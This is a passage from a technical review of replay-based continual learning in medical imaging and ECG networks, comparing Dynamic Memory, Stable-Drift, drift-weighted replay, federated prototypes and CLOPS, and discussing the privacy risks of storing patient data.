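Fine-tuning caused little forgetting here, so a buffer had little to prevent. The network trained only on scanner A scored 0.763 on scanner B, the same as Dynamic Memory with pseudo-domains after training on B's images. Further training raised scores substantially only on scanner D, where fine-tuning helped as much as any buffer did. Dynamic Memory scored about 0.02 higher than fine-tuning on scanners A and C and 0.04 higher on B. Joint training scored higher still, especially on B, which supplied only 720 of the stream's images.

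In the second test, a network located lung nodules on CT slices. It was scored by average precision, which summarises the share of detections that are correct as the network finds more of the nodules; 1 is perfect. Sources E, F and G came from one public collection but differed in scanner or image processing, and H was a separate collection.

| Method | E | F | G | H | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
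| No further training | 0.645 | 0.372 | 0.509 | 0.136 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.682 | 0.506 | 0.561 | 0.369 | 0.000 |
| Random replacement | 0.752 | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.394 | 0.007 |
| Dynamic Memory | 0.722 | 0.526 | 0.592 | 0.330 | 0.030 |
| With pseudo-domains | 0.750 | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.355 | 0.028 |
| GEM | 0.754 | 0.568 | 0.622 | 0.366 | 0.034 |
| MIR | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.611 | 0.363 | 0.031 |
| Joint training | 0.716 | 0.522 | 0.711 | 0.419 | – |

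Dynamic Memory with pseudo-domains scored about 0.06 higher than fine-tuning on each of the first three sources, but lower than both fine-tuning and random replacement on H. The nodules in H were smaller than those in the other collection (mean diameter 6.0 mm versus 8.3 mm), and a measure of style cannot detect a change in the lesions themselves. The results for F and G are imprecise because their test sets contained only 26 and 18 images.

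The comparison with random replacement favours Dynamic Memory less than it seems to, because that baseline loses older images faster than reservoir sampling would. It stored every new image in place of a random old one, so an image survived each arrival with probability 127/128. If H's 479 training images all came last, only about 3 of the 128 stored images would be older, compared with about 59 under reservoir sampling. The tests therefore support keeping images from older scanners, but they don't establish that choosing images by a measure of style works better than reservoir sampling. GEM and MIR did about as well as Dynamic Memory with pseudo-domains in both tests, although they also received the identity of the scanner.

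### Selecting by patient

A CT scan has many slices, so a buffer can fill up with near-duplicates from a few patients. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) spreads the buffer across patients while favouring the images that a network seems most likely to forget.

The method first trains a network at hospital 1, then fine-tunes a copy at hospital 2 with no protection against forgetting. For each slice from hospital 1, it compares the features that the two networks compute in their last two layers. It measures drift by cosine distance, which is 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Starting with the patients whose average drift is highest, it adds each patient's 30 slices with the most drift until the buffer is full. Training then restarts from the original network, and each batch that uses replay draws about half its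 slices from the buffer.

This rule requires all of hospital 1's data to still be available after hospital 2's data arrive, because forgetting can be measured only after the copy has been trained on hospital 2's data. If hospital 1 must delete its scans before then, the method cannot be used to choose the buffer.

Theofilou and colleagues tested it on detecting COVID-19, with 1,230 training patients from hospital 1 and 1,998 from hospital 2. The buffer held 30,000 slices, half of them from patients with COVID-19. They used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and a Swin Transformer, which is better suited to relating distant parts of an image. The table shows the percentage of test patients that each network diagnosed correctly by majority vote over each patient's slices. "Most drift overall" means a buffer of the slices with the most drift, regardless of patient.

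| Training at hospital 2 | Swin, hospital 1 | Swin, hospital 2 | ResNet, hospital 1 | ResNet, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.24 | 88.17 | 93.17 | 88.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.80 | 95.31 | 71.58 | 69.87 |
| Random replay | 92.21 | 90.70 | 87.29 | 79.01 |
| Most drift overall | 82.01 | 91.74 | 87.05 | 84.82 |
| Stable-Drift | 92.45 | 93.75 | 88.13 | 89.29 |

Fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, and random replay prevented most of it. Stable-Drift added very little protection. At hospital 1, its advantage over random replay amounts to less than one of the 281 test patients for the Swin network and between two and three for ResNet. Backward transfer for Swin was −0.018 with Stable-Drift and −0.020 with random replay; for ResNet it was −0.050 and −0.059. The tables include no measure of spread over repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

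The case for spreading the buffer over patients is stronger. When the slices with the most drift were chosen regardless of patient, the Swin network did 10 percentage points worse at hospital 1 than with random replay. Slices from one patient repeat much of the same information, like the repeated recordings discussed earlier, and a random draw already includes many patients.

The larger gains at hospital 2 are hard to interpret. COVID-19 was present in about 60% of patients at hospital 1 but in only 53 of the 448 test patients at hospital 2, so a model that classified every patient there as healthy would be 88.2% accurate. ResNet with Stable-Drift was barely above that, and with random replay it was well below. AUROC would have avoided this problem, but the study didn't report it.

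One of the ResNet results also looks inconsistent. After fine-tuning, the network classified 90.4% of slices at hospital 2 correctly, but only 69.9% of patients. If a majority vote was wrong for 30% of patients, at least about 15% of slices should have been wrong, rather than 9.6%, unless those patients had unusually few slices. Theofilou and colleagues compared their method only with fine-tuning, random replay and variants of their own rule, so the study doesn't show whether the method improves on MIR, GEM or Dynamic Memory.

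### Weighting replayed images by drift

The heart study by Ullah and colleagues also measures drift, but uses it to decide how strongly the network should learn from an image already retrieved from the buffer. The network outlined structures on ultrasound images from three public collections in turn. CAMUS, from 500 patients, has outlines of the left ventricle, the heart muscle and the left atrium. CardiacNet has labelled heart chambers. EchoNet-Dynamic, with 10,030 videos, has outlines of the left ventricle only, so during training on it the network can learn where the other structures are only from replayed images.

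The study's selection rule, reliability-guided replay, gives each image a priority score. Anatomical plausibility counts for 25% of the score, image quality, boundary length and plausibility over time for 20% each, and the number of structures for 15%. When the buffer reaches its limit of 1,800 images, a new image can replace the lowest-scoring one from a collection that has more than its target share. Training also reuses higher-scoring images more often.

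Drift-conditioned structural replay keeps this rule and adds a record of how the network responded to each image when the image entered the buffer. On every replay, the software measures how much the response has changed, on four scales from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.30 × features + 0.25 × class probabilities + 0.20 × boundary response + 0.25 × predicted structure

The last term compares the predicted outlines and the number of separate pieces in them, so it can register a small break in the heart muscle that barely changes the Dice score. The software rescales drift so that 0.05 or less becomes 0 and 0.50 or more becomes 1. It does the same for the boundary and structure terms, then computes two weights for the loss:

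boundary weight = 1 + 0.375 × (drift + boundary)

structure weight = 1 + 0.4 × drift + 0.6 × structure

For an image with rescaled values of 0.5 for drift, 0 for boundary and 1 for structure, the weights are 1.19 and 1.8. Errors in the heart muscle and atrium count 1.8 times as much in the structure part of the loss. The network is still trained to match the expert's outline, not its own earlier prediction.

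Ullah and colleagues compared the method with 11 others, running each three times. The table gives the average Dice score over the three collections at the end of training for nine of the 12 methods.

| Method | Final Dice | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.473 | −0.615 |
| EWC | 0.527 | −0.537 |
| LWF | 0.341 | −0.264 |
| Replay, oldest discarded first | 0.676 | −0.261 |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 0.850 | −0.002 |
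| DER++ | 0.850 | 0.055 |
| MIR | 0.853 | 0.024 |
| Reliability-guided replay | 0.872 | 0.049 |
| Drift-conditioned structural replay | 0.878 | 0.000 |

DER++ stores the network's earlier outputs along with the images and labels, and trains the network to match both the outputs and the labels. A plain reservoir removed almost all the forgetting, and neither DER++ nor MIR was noticeably better. The reliability-guided system, which also adjusts the overall strength of replay during training, added 0.022, and the drift weights added another 0.007.

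The drift weights had a larger effect on the outlines. On CardiacNet, the 95th-percentile distance between predicted and true outlines fell by 36%. Errors in the outline could matter if clinicians use it to calculate a chamber's volume, but the study didn't test that.

The method had lower backward transfer than reliability-guided replay despite its higher final score. Based on the published averages, its Dice score on the first two collections was 0.860 just after it learned each one, compared with 0.805 for reliability-guided replay. The drift weights therefore seem to have helped the network learn CardiacNet more than they helped it remember.

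It is also unclear whether drift is the right signal. The weights never fall below 1, so the method always puts at least as much emphasis on boundaries and structures as its control does. Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that giving all replayed images the same higher weight might produce some of the gain, and that a change in the network's response can correct an earlier mistake. They tested only one order of the collections. The method needed only 5% more training time and 8% more storage.

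### What replay can reveal about patients

If the buffer contains raw records, anyone who gains access to it can read them, and a hospital that passes it on is sharing patient data. The share of images in a buffer can understate the share of patients whose data it holds. Stable-Drift stored 9% of hospital 1's training slices, but filling the buffer at 30 slices per patient requires data from about 1,000 of the 1,230 patients, or 81%.

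The trained network can also leak information about patients. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data, for example from how confidently the network classifies it. If everyone in the training data had a particular disease, a successful attack reveals that person's diagnosis.

Replay may increase this risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that outliers, examples far from the centre of their class, are particularly vulnerable, even when the network generalises well. A buffer that favours unusual images may therefore keep images from the patients most at risk. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) found that a network trained on handwritten digits leaked more about membership the longer it trained, and replay trains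 the network on stored examples many times.

*Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (2026) found the opposite when it directly measured vulnerability to membership inference in networks that identify people by how they walk. The vulnerability fell slightly as the replayed share of old data rose from zero to 30%, which the paper attributes to the network processing more data. The experiment didn't involve medical records, and its attacker could not inspect the network's weights. It is therefore still unknown whether replay makes a clinical network leak more, but storing records for replay certainly exposes them.

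Synthetic replay avoids storing the originals. A second network learns to generate examples like the old ones, and the old model labels them. Aljundi and colleagues also built a version of MIR that searches for generated examples on which the next update would make the model perform worse. However, the generator can also forget, and theirs tended to produce blurred images and mixtures of classes. In 2019 they considered it an open problem to train a generator continually on even small colour photographs. They instead stored compressed images and rebuilt them with a decoder. This saves space but gives little privacy, because anyone with the decoder can rebuild the images too.

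Synthetic images can also resemble real people. *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026) measured this for networks that detect forged photographs of faces by trying to link the replayed images to the original faces, first with a face-recognition network and then with a measure of visual similarity. For its own condensed images, these attacks had AUROCs of 0.434 and 0.376, lower than for the rival methods. But an AUROC below 0.5 is no safer than 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, because an attacker who knew that the ranking was backwards could reverse it and get 0.566 and 0.624. These figures are for faces, and the risk for medical scans could be higher or lower.

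### Stored features and federated training

A hospital can store the features that a network computes from images instead of the images themselves. WUPERR, a sepsis model, replays stored features. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) combined stored features with federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own computers and sends only the changed weights to a server. The server averages the copies, giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and returns the result for another round. In federated continual learning, the data at each hospital also change over time, so the shared network can forget what it learned from earlier periods and from individual hospitals.

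Each hospital in the study keeps up to 20 prototypes per class. A prototype is a list of features typical of a group of images, along with the outputs the network gave for it. Later training penalises the network for changing those outputs. The penalty affects only the final layer, because the stored features are the output of the layers before it. The method therefore adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which acts on the whole network.

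Sinhal and colleagues also add noise for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. At every step, each hospital computes a separate gradient for each image, shrinks any longer than 1, sums all the gradients, and adds random noise before updating the weights. Increasing the noise's standard deviation, σ, gives more privacy.

The researchers simulated four hospitals by dividing one public collection of chest X-rays. The labels covered six findings in the first period, eight in the second and ten in the third. The table gives the final average AUROC and how far scores on earlier tasks fell, on average, from their best.

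| Training | AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in each period | 0.804 | 0.097 |
| Prototypes | 0.843 | 0.041 |
| EWC | 0.850 | 0.038 |
| Prototypes and EWC | 0.862 | 0.020 |
| The same, with noise of σ = 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.022 |
| The same, with noise of σ = 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.030 |
| All periods together, no noise | 0.868 | 0.012 |

EWC, which stores no examples or features, did slightly better than prototypes alone on the X-ray tasks. In Ullah and colleagues' heart study, however, EWC reached a final Dice of 0.527, compared with 0.850 for a plain reservoir. How much performance is lost by keeping no patient data therefore depends heavily on the tasks. The X-ray tasks came from one collection and mainly added findings, while the heart study changed the source of the images and also removed labels.

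The moderate noise lowered the AUROC by 0.003 and the strong noise by 0.016. On X-rays from a Boston hospital that supplied no training data, the AUROC was 0.820 with moderate noise, 0.808 with strong noise and 0.784 after fine-tuning. These figures warrant some caution because the paper's abstract doesn't match its results. The abstract reports gains of 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points over ordinary federated training and fine-tuning, but the results show a gain of 5.5 points over fine-tuning and a loss of 0.9 points against federated training on all periods together.

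Sinhal and colleagues did not test privacy with an attack, so their evidence for it is the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Under this guarantee, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small probability of failure. They estimate that ε was "in the single-digit range", which covers very different levels of protection, because the maximum factor is about 2.7 if ε is 1 and about 8,100 if ε is 9.

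The guarantee applies to each X-ray, not each patient, and the collection has an average of 3.4 X-rays per patient. For a patient with three X-rays, the limit on ε is three times as high. The guarantee also doesn't cover the prototypes on each hospital's own computers, which contain no added noise. Sinhal and colleagues acknowledge that these prototypes might still reveal information about patients.

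## Learned example weights and uncertainty-based replay in CLOPS

CLOPS (continual learning of physiological signals) is a replay method that Kiyasseh and colleagues published in 2021 for networks that classify heart rhythms from ECGs. Earlier work on continual learning in medicine had mostly applied existing methods to chest X-rays. CLOPS learns a weight for every training example, uses these weights to choose which ECGs to store, and later replays the stored ECGs on which the network's predictions are least stable. It outperformed fine-tuning in all four of its test sequences, but some of the experiments meant to explain why are hard to reconcile with the method's formulas.

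### A learned weight for each example

During training, CLOPS multiplies the loss L on each new example by a number β, which starts at 1. Kiyasseh and colleagues call these numbers task-instance parameters, because every example in every task has its own. The network doesn't use them to make predictions.

Gradient descent adjusts β along with the network's weights. The gradient of β × L with respect to β is L, which is positive, so each step lowers β, and lowers it faster for examples with a high loss. With nothing to stop this, every β would approach zero and the network would stop learning, as the researchers confirmed in practice. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from 1. For one example, the quantity to minimise is

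β × L + λ(β − 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight comes to rest where the derivative, L + 2λ(β − 1), is zero:

β = 1 − L/(2λ)

With λ = 10, the value used in the main experiments, hard examples count slightly less than easy ones. If the network gives the correct rhythm a probability of about 82%, the example has a loss of 0.2 and a resting weight of 0.99. If the probability is about 14%, the loss is 2.0 and the resting weight is 0.90.

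Kiyasseh and colleagues don't give this resting value. The calculation assumes that training averages both the loss and the penalty over the batch, but their equation doesn't make clear whether the penalty is averaged. If training averages only the loss, the resting weight for a loss of 2.0 would be 0.994 in a batch of 16 new examples, even closer to 1.

### Storing easy ECGs and replaying uncertain ones

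The final value of β is an unreliable measure of an example's difficulty, because two examples can swap ranks in the last few epochs (passes through the data). CLOPS therefore records β after every epoch and computes the area under its curve with the trapezoidal rule, which adds up the averages of neighbouring values. For example, weights of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 give an area of 0.995 + 0.985 = 1.98. A large area means the loss was low for most of training. At the end of each task, CLOPS stores the 25% of examples with the largest areas, which are the easiest.

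In later tasks, CLOPS chooses what to replay with the help of dropout, which switches off a random selection of values inside the network. Developers normally use dropout only during training. CLOPS also applies it to the buffer, running each stored ECG through the network 20 times with a different random selection each time. It then measures how much the 20 predictions disagree, using a score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

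BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two possible rhythms, it is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. If half of the 20 runs give one rhythm a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each run has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so BALD, the difference, is 0.53 bits. If all 20 runs gave 50%, BALD would be zero. A high score therefore means that the ECG's diagnosis changes when the network changes slightly, which suggests that the ECG lies near the boundary between two rhythms.

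Before each epoch, CLOPS ranks the stored ECGs from each earlier task by this score and replays the top half. The loss for a batch is the weighted average loss on new examples, including the penalty, plus the unweighted average loss on replayed ones. Because each group is averaged separately, the two have roughly equal influence whatever their sizes.

CLOPS can store easy examples and replay uncertain ones without contradiction because it makes the two choices at different times. If an ECG was easy when CLOPS stored it and now produces unstable predictions, the network may be forgetting it. Easy examples are also less likely to have wrong labels. These reasons are plausible, but Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2020) based their own case for storing easy examples on an experiment. *CLOPS*, the preprint of their journal paper, compared storing the easiest and the hardest examples. Storing the hardest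 gave clearly lower AUROCs when the buffer and the replayed share were both small, and about the same AUROC when the buffer held at least half of the data.

The storage rule could leave out rare conditions because it ranks all of a task's examples together and reserves no space for each rhythm. If one rhythm is common and easy to recognise while another is rare and hard to recognise, the stored quarter may contain few or no examples of the rare one. Reservoir sampling can also miss a rare condition by chance, but this rule would tend to exclude it every time.

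### Four datasets and four sequences

The researchers tested CLOPS on four public datasets. They used a small network, with about 36,000 weights, that read one ECG lead at a time and classified it as one heart rhythm. A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one angle, and a standard recording has 12. No patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

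| What changes | Data | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Cardiology: 292 patients, 12 labels | Six pairs of labels |
| Period | Chapman: 10,646 patients, 4 rhythms | Three parts of the year |
| Sensor | PhysioNet 2020: 6,876 patients, 9 labels | 12 leads |
| Institution | Chapman, PhysioNet 2017 and Cardiology | Three datasets |

Most of the later analyses depend on the disease sequence, which was by far the smallest. The test sets for its six pairs had 77 to 703 ECG segments each, all from 62 patients. The smallest pair had 179 training segments.

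According to the preprint, each segment in this sequence covered 256 measurements taken at 200 per second, or 1.28 seconds. That is one to two heartbeats at a normal rate, but some of the labels describe longer patterns. In trigeminy, for example, every third beat is abnormal, so a network given only two beats has to rely on indirect signs.

In the institution sequence, patients, equipment and labels changed together. Chapman has four rhythm labels, and PhysioNet 2017 has the labels normal, atrial fibrillation, other and noisy. Cardiology has 12 labels, and its ECGs were recorded with a chest patch. In the sensor sequence, every task contained the same patients, so it tested how well a network learns new views of hearts it has already seen.

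### Results in each sequence

Kiyasseh and colleagues compared CLOPS with fine-tuning, joint training and two replay methods. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) adjusts training steps that would raise the loss on stored examples. Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) replays the stored examples whose loss a training step would raise most. Each cell below gives the final average AUROC, then backward transfer (BWT), both averaged over five runs.

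| Method | Diseases | Period | Sensor | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.770, 0.037 | 0.824, −0.020 | 0.687, −0.041 | 0.589, −0.203 |
| GEM | 0.544, −0.024 | No solution | 0.502, −0.025 | No solution |
| MIR | 0.753, 0.009 | 0.856, −0.007 | 0.716, −0.022 | 0.631, −0.140 |
| CLOPS | 0.796, 0.053 | 0.834, −0.018 | 0.731, −0.011 | 0.664, −0.110 |
| Joint training | 0.701, – | 0.971, – | 0.730, – | 0.825, – |

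In the institutions experiment, CLOPS raised the AUROC by 0.075 over fine-tuning, closing about 32% of the 0.236 gap between fine-tuning and joint training. MIR closed 18%.

Forgetting explains less than half of the remaining gap to joint training. The average AUROC just after each task was learned can be calculated from the table as the final average minus BWT × (T−1)/T, where T is the number of tasks. For CLOPS this gives 0.664 + 0.110 × 2/3 = 0.737. Forgetting then lowered the average by 0.073, but preventing all forgetting would still have left the network 0.088 below joint training.

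When trained on one period after another, MIR did better than CLOPS, and both did far worse than joint training. Forgetting lowered CLOPS's AUROC by only 0.012. Its main difficulty was learning the third period. On validation data, CLOPS kept its AUROC above 0.90 on the first two periods while it trained on the third. Its final average was 0.834, so its AUROC on the third period was probably about 0.70 or lower.

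CLOPS learned the third period faster than fine-tuning did. It reached an AUROC of about 0.62 after one epoch, while fine-tuning needed 20. Kiyasseh and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the learned weights.

The fine-tuned network started the third period at about 0.50, no better than guessing. A change of season seems unlikely to make a network that had learned four rhythms over two periods fail completely on the same rhythms in the next. Some other difference in the data or its preparation may be responsible, so the sequence is weak evidence about seasonal change.

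**Sensors.** CLOPS matched joint training. Without replay, training on lead V1 lowered the AUROC on lead I from 0.725 to 0.475. The researchers suggest this happened because the two leads record the heart from nearly opposite directions. CLOPS prevented most of these drops, although the AUROC on lead aVR still fell temporarily from about 0.75 to 0.65.

**Diseases.** BWT was positive even for fine-tuning, although the model did forget in this sequence. Its AUROC on the first pair of labels fell from about 0.92 to 0.30, the drop mentioned earlier, within a few epochs of moving to the second pair, and later recovered to about 0.78. BWT doesn't capture most of this because it only compares performance just after a task with performance at the end of the sequence.

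Kiyasseh and colleagues therefore added two measures. BWTₜ is the average change in performance on a task after exactly t further tasks. BWT_λ first averages each task's changes over all later stages, then averages over tasks. Suppose the AUROC on a task is 0.90 when the model learns it, 0.50 after the next task and 0.85 after a second and final one. The task contributes −0.05 to ordinary BWT, −0.40 to BWT₁ and −0.225 to BWT_λ.

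In the disease sequence, BWT_λ was −0.176 for fine-tuning, −0.046 for MIR and 0.008 for CLOPS, so CLOPS protected the network between tasks. In the institution sequence, however, MIR did better than CLOPS on both new measures, with −0.018 against −0.063 for BWTₜ and −0.036 against −0.049 for BWT_λ. CLOPS was ahead there only on final AUROC and ordinary BWT.

### How strong the comparisons were

GEM performed close to chance in two sequences, and in the other two its software could not solve the optimisation problem that adjusts each training step. By the same calculation as before, its average AUROC on the disease pairs was only 0.564 just after training on them. GEM therefore failed to learn the tasks rather than forgetting them, so outperforming it here is weak evidence for CLOPS. Because GEM had matched training on shuffled data in the rotated-digit experiment, its failure here probably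 reflects how the researchers adapted it, or how poorly it suits long training on each task.

MIR is the stronger competing method, but in the main comparison on the disease sequence it did worse than fine-tuning, which uses no replay. That comparison replayed one stored example for each new one. When Kiyasseh and colleagues halved the amount of replay, MIR's AUROC rose from 0.753 to 0.801, slightly above the 0.796 for CLOPS. The standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.013 for both, so the two methods are effectively tied. The preprint reports this result in an appendix, but the main comparison in both versions of the paper uses the setting in which MIR did worse.

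This doesn't show that MIR is better, because CLOPS also improves with other settings. Its AUROC on validation data rose to 0.832 when it stored and replayed everything. A fair test would tune both methods on validation data with the same buffer size, then compare them once on the test set. The evidence supports the paper's claim that CLOPS outperformed MIR in three of four sequences only for the settings tested.

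Joint training is also a poor reference point in the disease sequence, because it required classification among all 12 labels, whereas the other methods involved only two at a time. Kiyasseh and colleagues offer this as one reason for its low AUROC. They also suggest that a good order of tasks may help a network learn.

The published descriptions also differ on whether the network received a task label. In the journal paper, each pair has its own output layer, which requires a task label. The preprint and Kiyasseh's later doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning with Limited Labelled Cardiac Data* (2021), describe a single output layer and no task label. All three report the same scores, so at least one description must be wrong.

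The survey *Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks in Physiological Signal Data* (Li, Li and Yuan, 2024) classifies CLOPS as class-incremental, the setting in which a model must choose among everything it has learned. This overstates what the disease sequence tested, because the network only ever had to separate two labels. The AUROC of 0.796 therefore does not show how well it would diagnose a patient who might have any of the 12.

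### The contribution of each part

To find out which parts of CLOPS mattered, the researchers replaced them with random choices and measured AUROC on validation data from the disease sequence. With 10% of the data stored and half of that replayed, fully random replay scored 0.672. Using the learned weights to adjust the loss and choose what to store raised this to 0.804. In a separate comparison, with 10% stored and 10% of that replayed, choosing what to replay by BALD raised the score from 0.703 to 0.796.

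The two benefits don't seem to be additive. The preprint reports an AUROC of about 0.758 for the complete method in the second pair of settings. If the preprint and the journal paper report the same runs, BALD did better with random storage than with the learned weights and easy examples. With so little replay, the storage rule may have reduced performance.

The effect of the weights on the loss is puzzling too. When the buffer holds all the old data, no examples need to be selected for storage, so a comparison with random replay isolates this effect. Kiyasseh and colleagues report a gain of about 12 percentage points in AUROC, and suggest that the weights focus training on useful examples.

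However, the weights were nearly all the same. The average area was about 18.85 for a hard pair of labels and 18.95 for an easier one. The largest possible area is 19, because twenty recorded values have 19 intervals between them, so the average weights were about 0.992 and 0.997. At most 8% of the examples in the harder pair could have had an average weight of 0.90 or less. Changing the influence of most examples by about 1% seems unlikely to raise the AUROC by 12 points, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

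CLOPS normally applies the learned weights only to new examples. When Kiyasseh and colleagues also applied them to replayed examples, the AUROC rose slightly in the disease and sensor sequences (to 0.800 and 0.741) but fell to 0.818 in the period sequence. BWT was slightly worse in all three, so they left replayed examples unweighted.

The method of measuring uncertainty greatly affected performance. Two alternatives to BALD with dropout, which altered the ECG instead of the network, gave AUROCs of 0.674 and 0.716, both lower than fine-tuning. The number of dropout runs mattered less, with AUROCs of 0.765 for 5 runs, 0.781 for 10, 0.796 for 20 and 0.785 for 50. The benefit of replaying examples with uncertain predictions therefore depends on how developers measure uncertainty.

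### Why ranking by loss did worse

Since β falls when the loss is high, a simpler method would dispense with β and store the examples with the smallest area under their loss curve. Kiyasseh and colleagues tried this:

| Storage rule | Diseases | Period | Sensor | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| Loss | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.730 | 0.615 |

They conclude that the learned weights and the loss are not interchangeable, but the formula for the resting weight implies that the two should be. If every β stayed at 1 − L/20, the area under β would equal a constant minus one twentieth of the area under the loss. The example with the largest area under β would then always be the one with the smallest area under the loss, and both rules would store the same ECGs. The gap of 0.111 in the disease sequence therefore needs another explanation. The two explanations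 below are inferences from the method's description, and the researchers did not test them.

The first is that the weights lag behind the loss, because each weight changes gradually and still reflects losses from earlier epochs. For example, one ECG might have losses of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1 over three epochs, and another might have a loss of 0.5 each time. The areas under their loss curves are 0.9 and 1.0, so the first ECG ranks higher by loss. If gradient descent updates each β once per epoch with a learning rate of 0.01, the first ECG's weights are 0.985, 0.987 and 0.989, an area of 1.974. The second's are 0.995, 0.991 and 0.988, an area of 1.982, so the second ranks higher by weight. CLOPS may therefore rank ECGs that were easy from the start above those that had a high initial loss but that the network learned quickly.

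Second, the experiment may have changed more than the storage rule. Kiyasseh and colleagues describe the two systems as otherwise alike, but also say the alternative tracked the loss in place of the learned weights. If the alternative also trained without those weights, the comparison combines their effect on the training loss with their effect on which ECGs were stored. Using the same training loss for both systems and recording which ECGs each rule stored would separate the two effects.

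Another experiment, which ranked examples by the area under β² instead of β, suggests caution about either explanation. It gave consistently lower AUROCs, even though squaring a β close to 1 roughly doubles its distance from 1 and so hardly changes the ranking. Two rules that store almost the same ECGs should produce similar networks. If their results differ noticeably, some of the other differences between storage rules may also come from unstable training on such small tasks.

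### Task order and difficulty

Hospitals can't choose the order in which new diseases or scanners arrive, so the researchers shuffled the six disease pairs and repeated the experiment. Fine-tuning's score fell from 0.770 to 0.672, while CLOPS again scored 0.796. This is one of the better results for CLOPS, although it covers only one new order and doesn't include MIR. It also suggests that fine-tuning beat MIR partly because the original order was favourable.

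They then used the learned weights to order the tasks. They fitted a normal distribution to the areas for each disease pair, treated a higher mean as a sign of an easier task, and measured how much the distributions overlapped to find similar tasks. One sequence, the curriculum, began with the easiest pair and moved through similar pairs to the hardest, while another, the anti-curriculum, began with the hardest.

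| Order | Final AUROC | BWT | AUROC when learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.796 | 0.053 | 0.752 |
| Curriculum | 0.744 | 0.087 | 0.672 |
| Anti-curriculum | 0.783 | 0.058 | 0.735 |

The last column is calculated from the other two as before. Kiyasseh and colleagues take the curriculum's higher BWT as evidence that the weights measure difficulty. This evidence is weak, because the curriculum also had the lowest final AUROC, and its tasks started from a much lower level, which left more room for later improvement. Kiyasseh and colleagues suggest that remembering earlier tasks made it harder to learn the current one. The low final AUROC also makes this order a poor choice for a clinical model.

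Individual ECGs provide more direct evidence. In the disease sequence, the recordings with the lowest and highest areas were both labelled "normal sinus rhythm", but the supposedly harder one showed ST elevation, a raised section of the trace that often accompanies a heart attack. In the sensor sequence, the recordings with the lowest and highest areas were both labelled atrial fibrillation, and the supposedly harder one was noisy. These examples make sense, but they are only two recordings from each sequence.

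Kiyasseh adds that the recording with ST elevation may have the wrong label. A low weight can therefore mean a difficult patient, a noisy signal or a labelling mistake. The weights could help find recordings that a cardiologist should check, but they measure difficulty for one network during training, which may differ from difficulty for a doctor. The disease pairs with the lowest and highest average areas stayed the same when the task order was shuffled, so the measure is at least fairly stable to that change.

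### The cost of the buffer

CLOPS stores a quarter of each task's training data, far more than the 128 images in the Dynamic Memory experiments. In the sensor sequence, each lead had 11,598 training segments. By the time the network reached the twelfth lead, the buffer held about 31,900 segments from the other 11, nearly three times as many as the new task had. CLOPS replayed half of them in every epoch, so the network trained on more old data than new.

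The dropout runs add to the computation. At that stage, the network had to make about 638,000 predictions before each epoch to decide what to replay. Kiyasseh and colleagues criticise MIR for needing several passes through the network per batch, but CLOPS also needs a lot of computation, and they don't report training times for either. According to the thesis, both storage and computation grow with the number of tasks.

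The journal paper lists privacy as its first limitation. A medical expert told the researchers that a hospital could use CLOPS if the stored ECGs were anonymous and stayed within the same institution. A hospital could meet that condition when it replaces its equipment or encounters new diseases, but the condition would rule out the institution sequence, in which a network training on one institution's ECGs replays those of another. The researchers suggest storing the network's internal features instead of raw data, or adding differential privacy, but they tested neither.

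They also acknowledge that their network read one lead and gave one answer, while hospitals usually record 12 leads together and a patient can have several rhythm disorders at once. They call for a prospective trial, on patients who arrive after the model is complete, before anyone uses such a system in care.

### CLOPS in later ECG research

There is little independent evidence about CLOPS itself. The preprint, the journal paper and the thesis describe work by the same researchers and share many results. The code and all four datasets are public, so other groups could check the weighting and storage experiments.

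*Separating Expert Retention from Autonomous Source Inference* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites CLOPS but tests only a simpler form of replay. Lu, Liu and colleagues trained networks on four ECG collections, one after another, to separate normal from abnormal recordings. Fine-tuning scored a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.705. Replay with 256 stored recordings per collection scored 0.714, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Replay's BWT was slightly worse (−0.096, against −0.088 for fine-tuning).

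That buffer held only 1.5% to 3.1% of each collection's training data, compared with 25% in CLOPS, so the result doesn't contradict the gains Kiyasseh and colleagues report. It shows that a small buffer can fail on ECGs, even though such buffers worked well in some imaging studies. Lu and colleagues obtained a higher score, 0.778, by freezing a large pretrained network and adding a separate classifier for each collection. They did not test whether learned weights or BALD would improve replay with the same 256 recordings.

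## Separate parameters for each task or hospital

The separate classifiers that Lu and colleagues added for each ECG collection are an example of task-specific parameters. Such parameters can rule out forgetting without any stored patient records, as long as the system knows which ones a patient needs. (They are unrelated to the task-instance parameters in CLOPS, which weight training examples.)

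### Why frozen weights prevent forgetting

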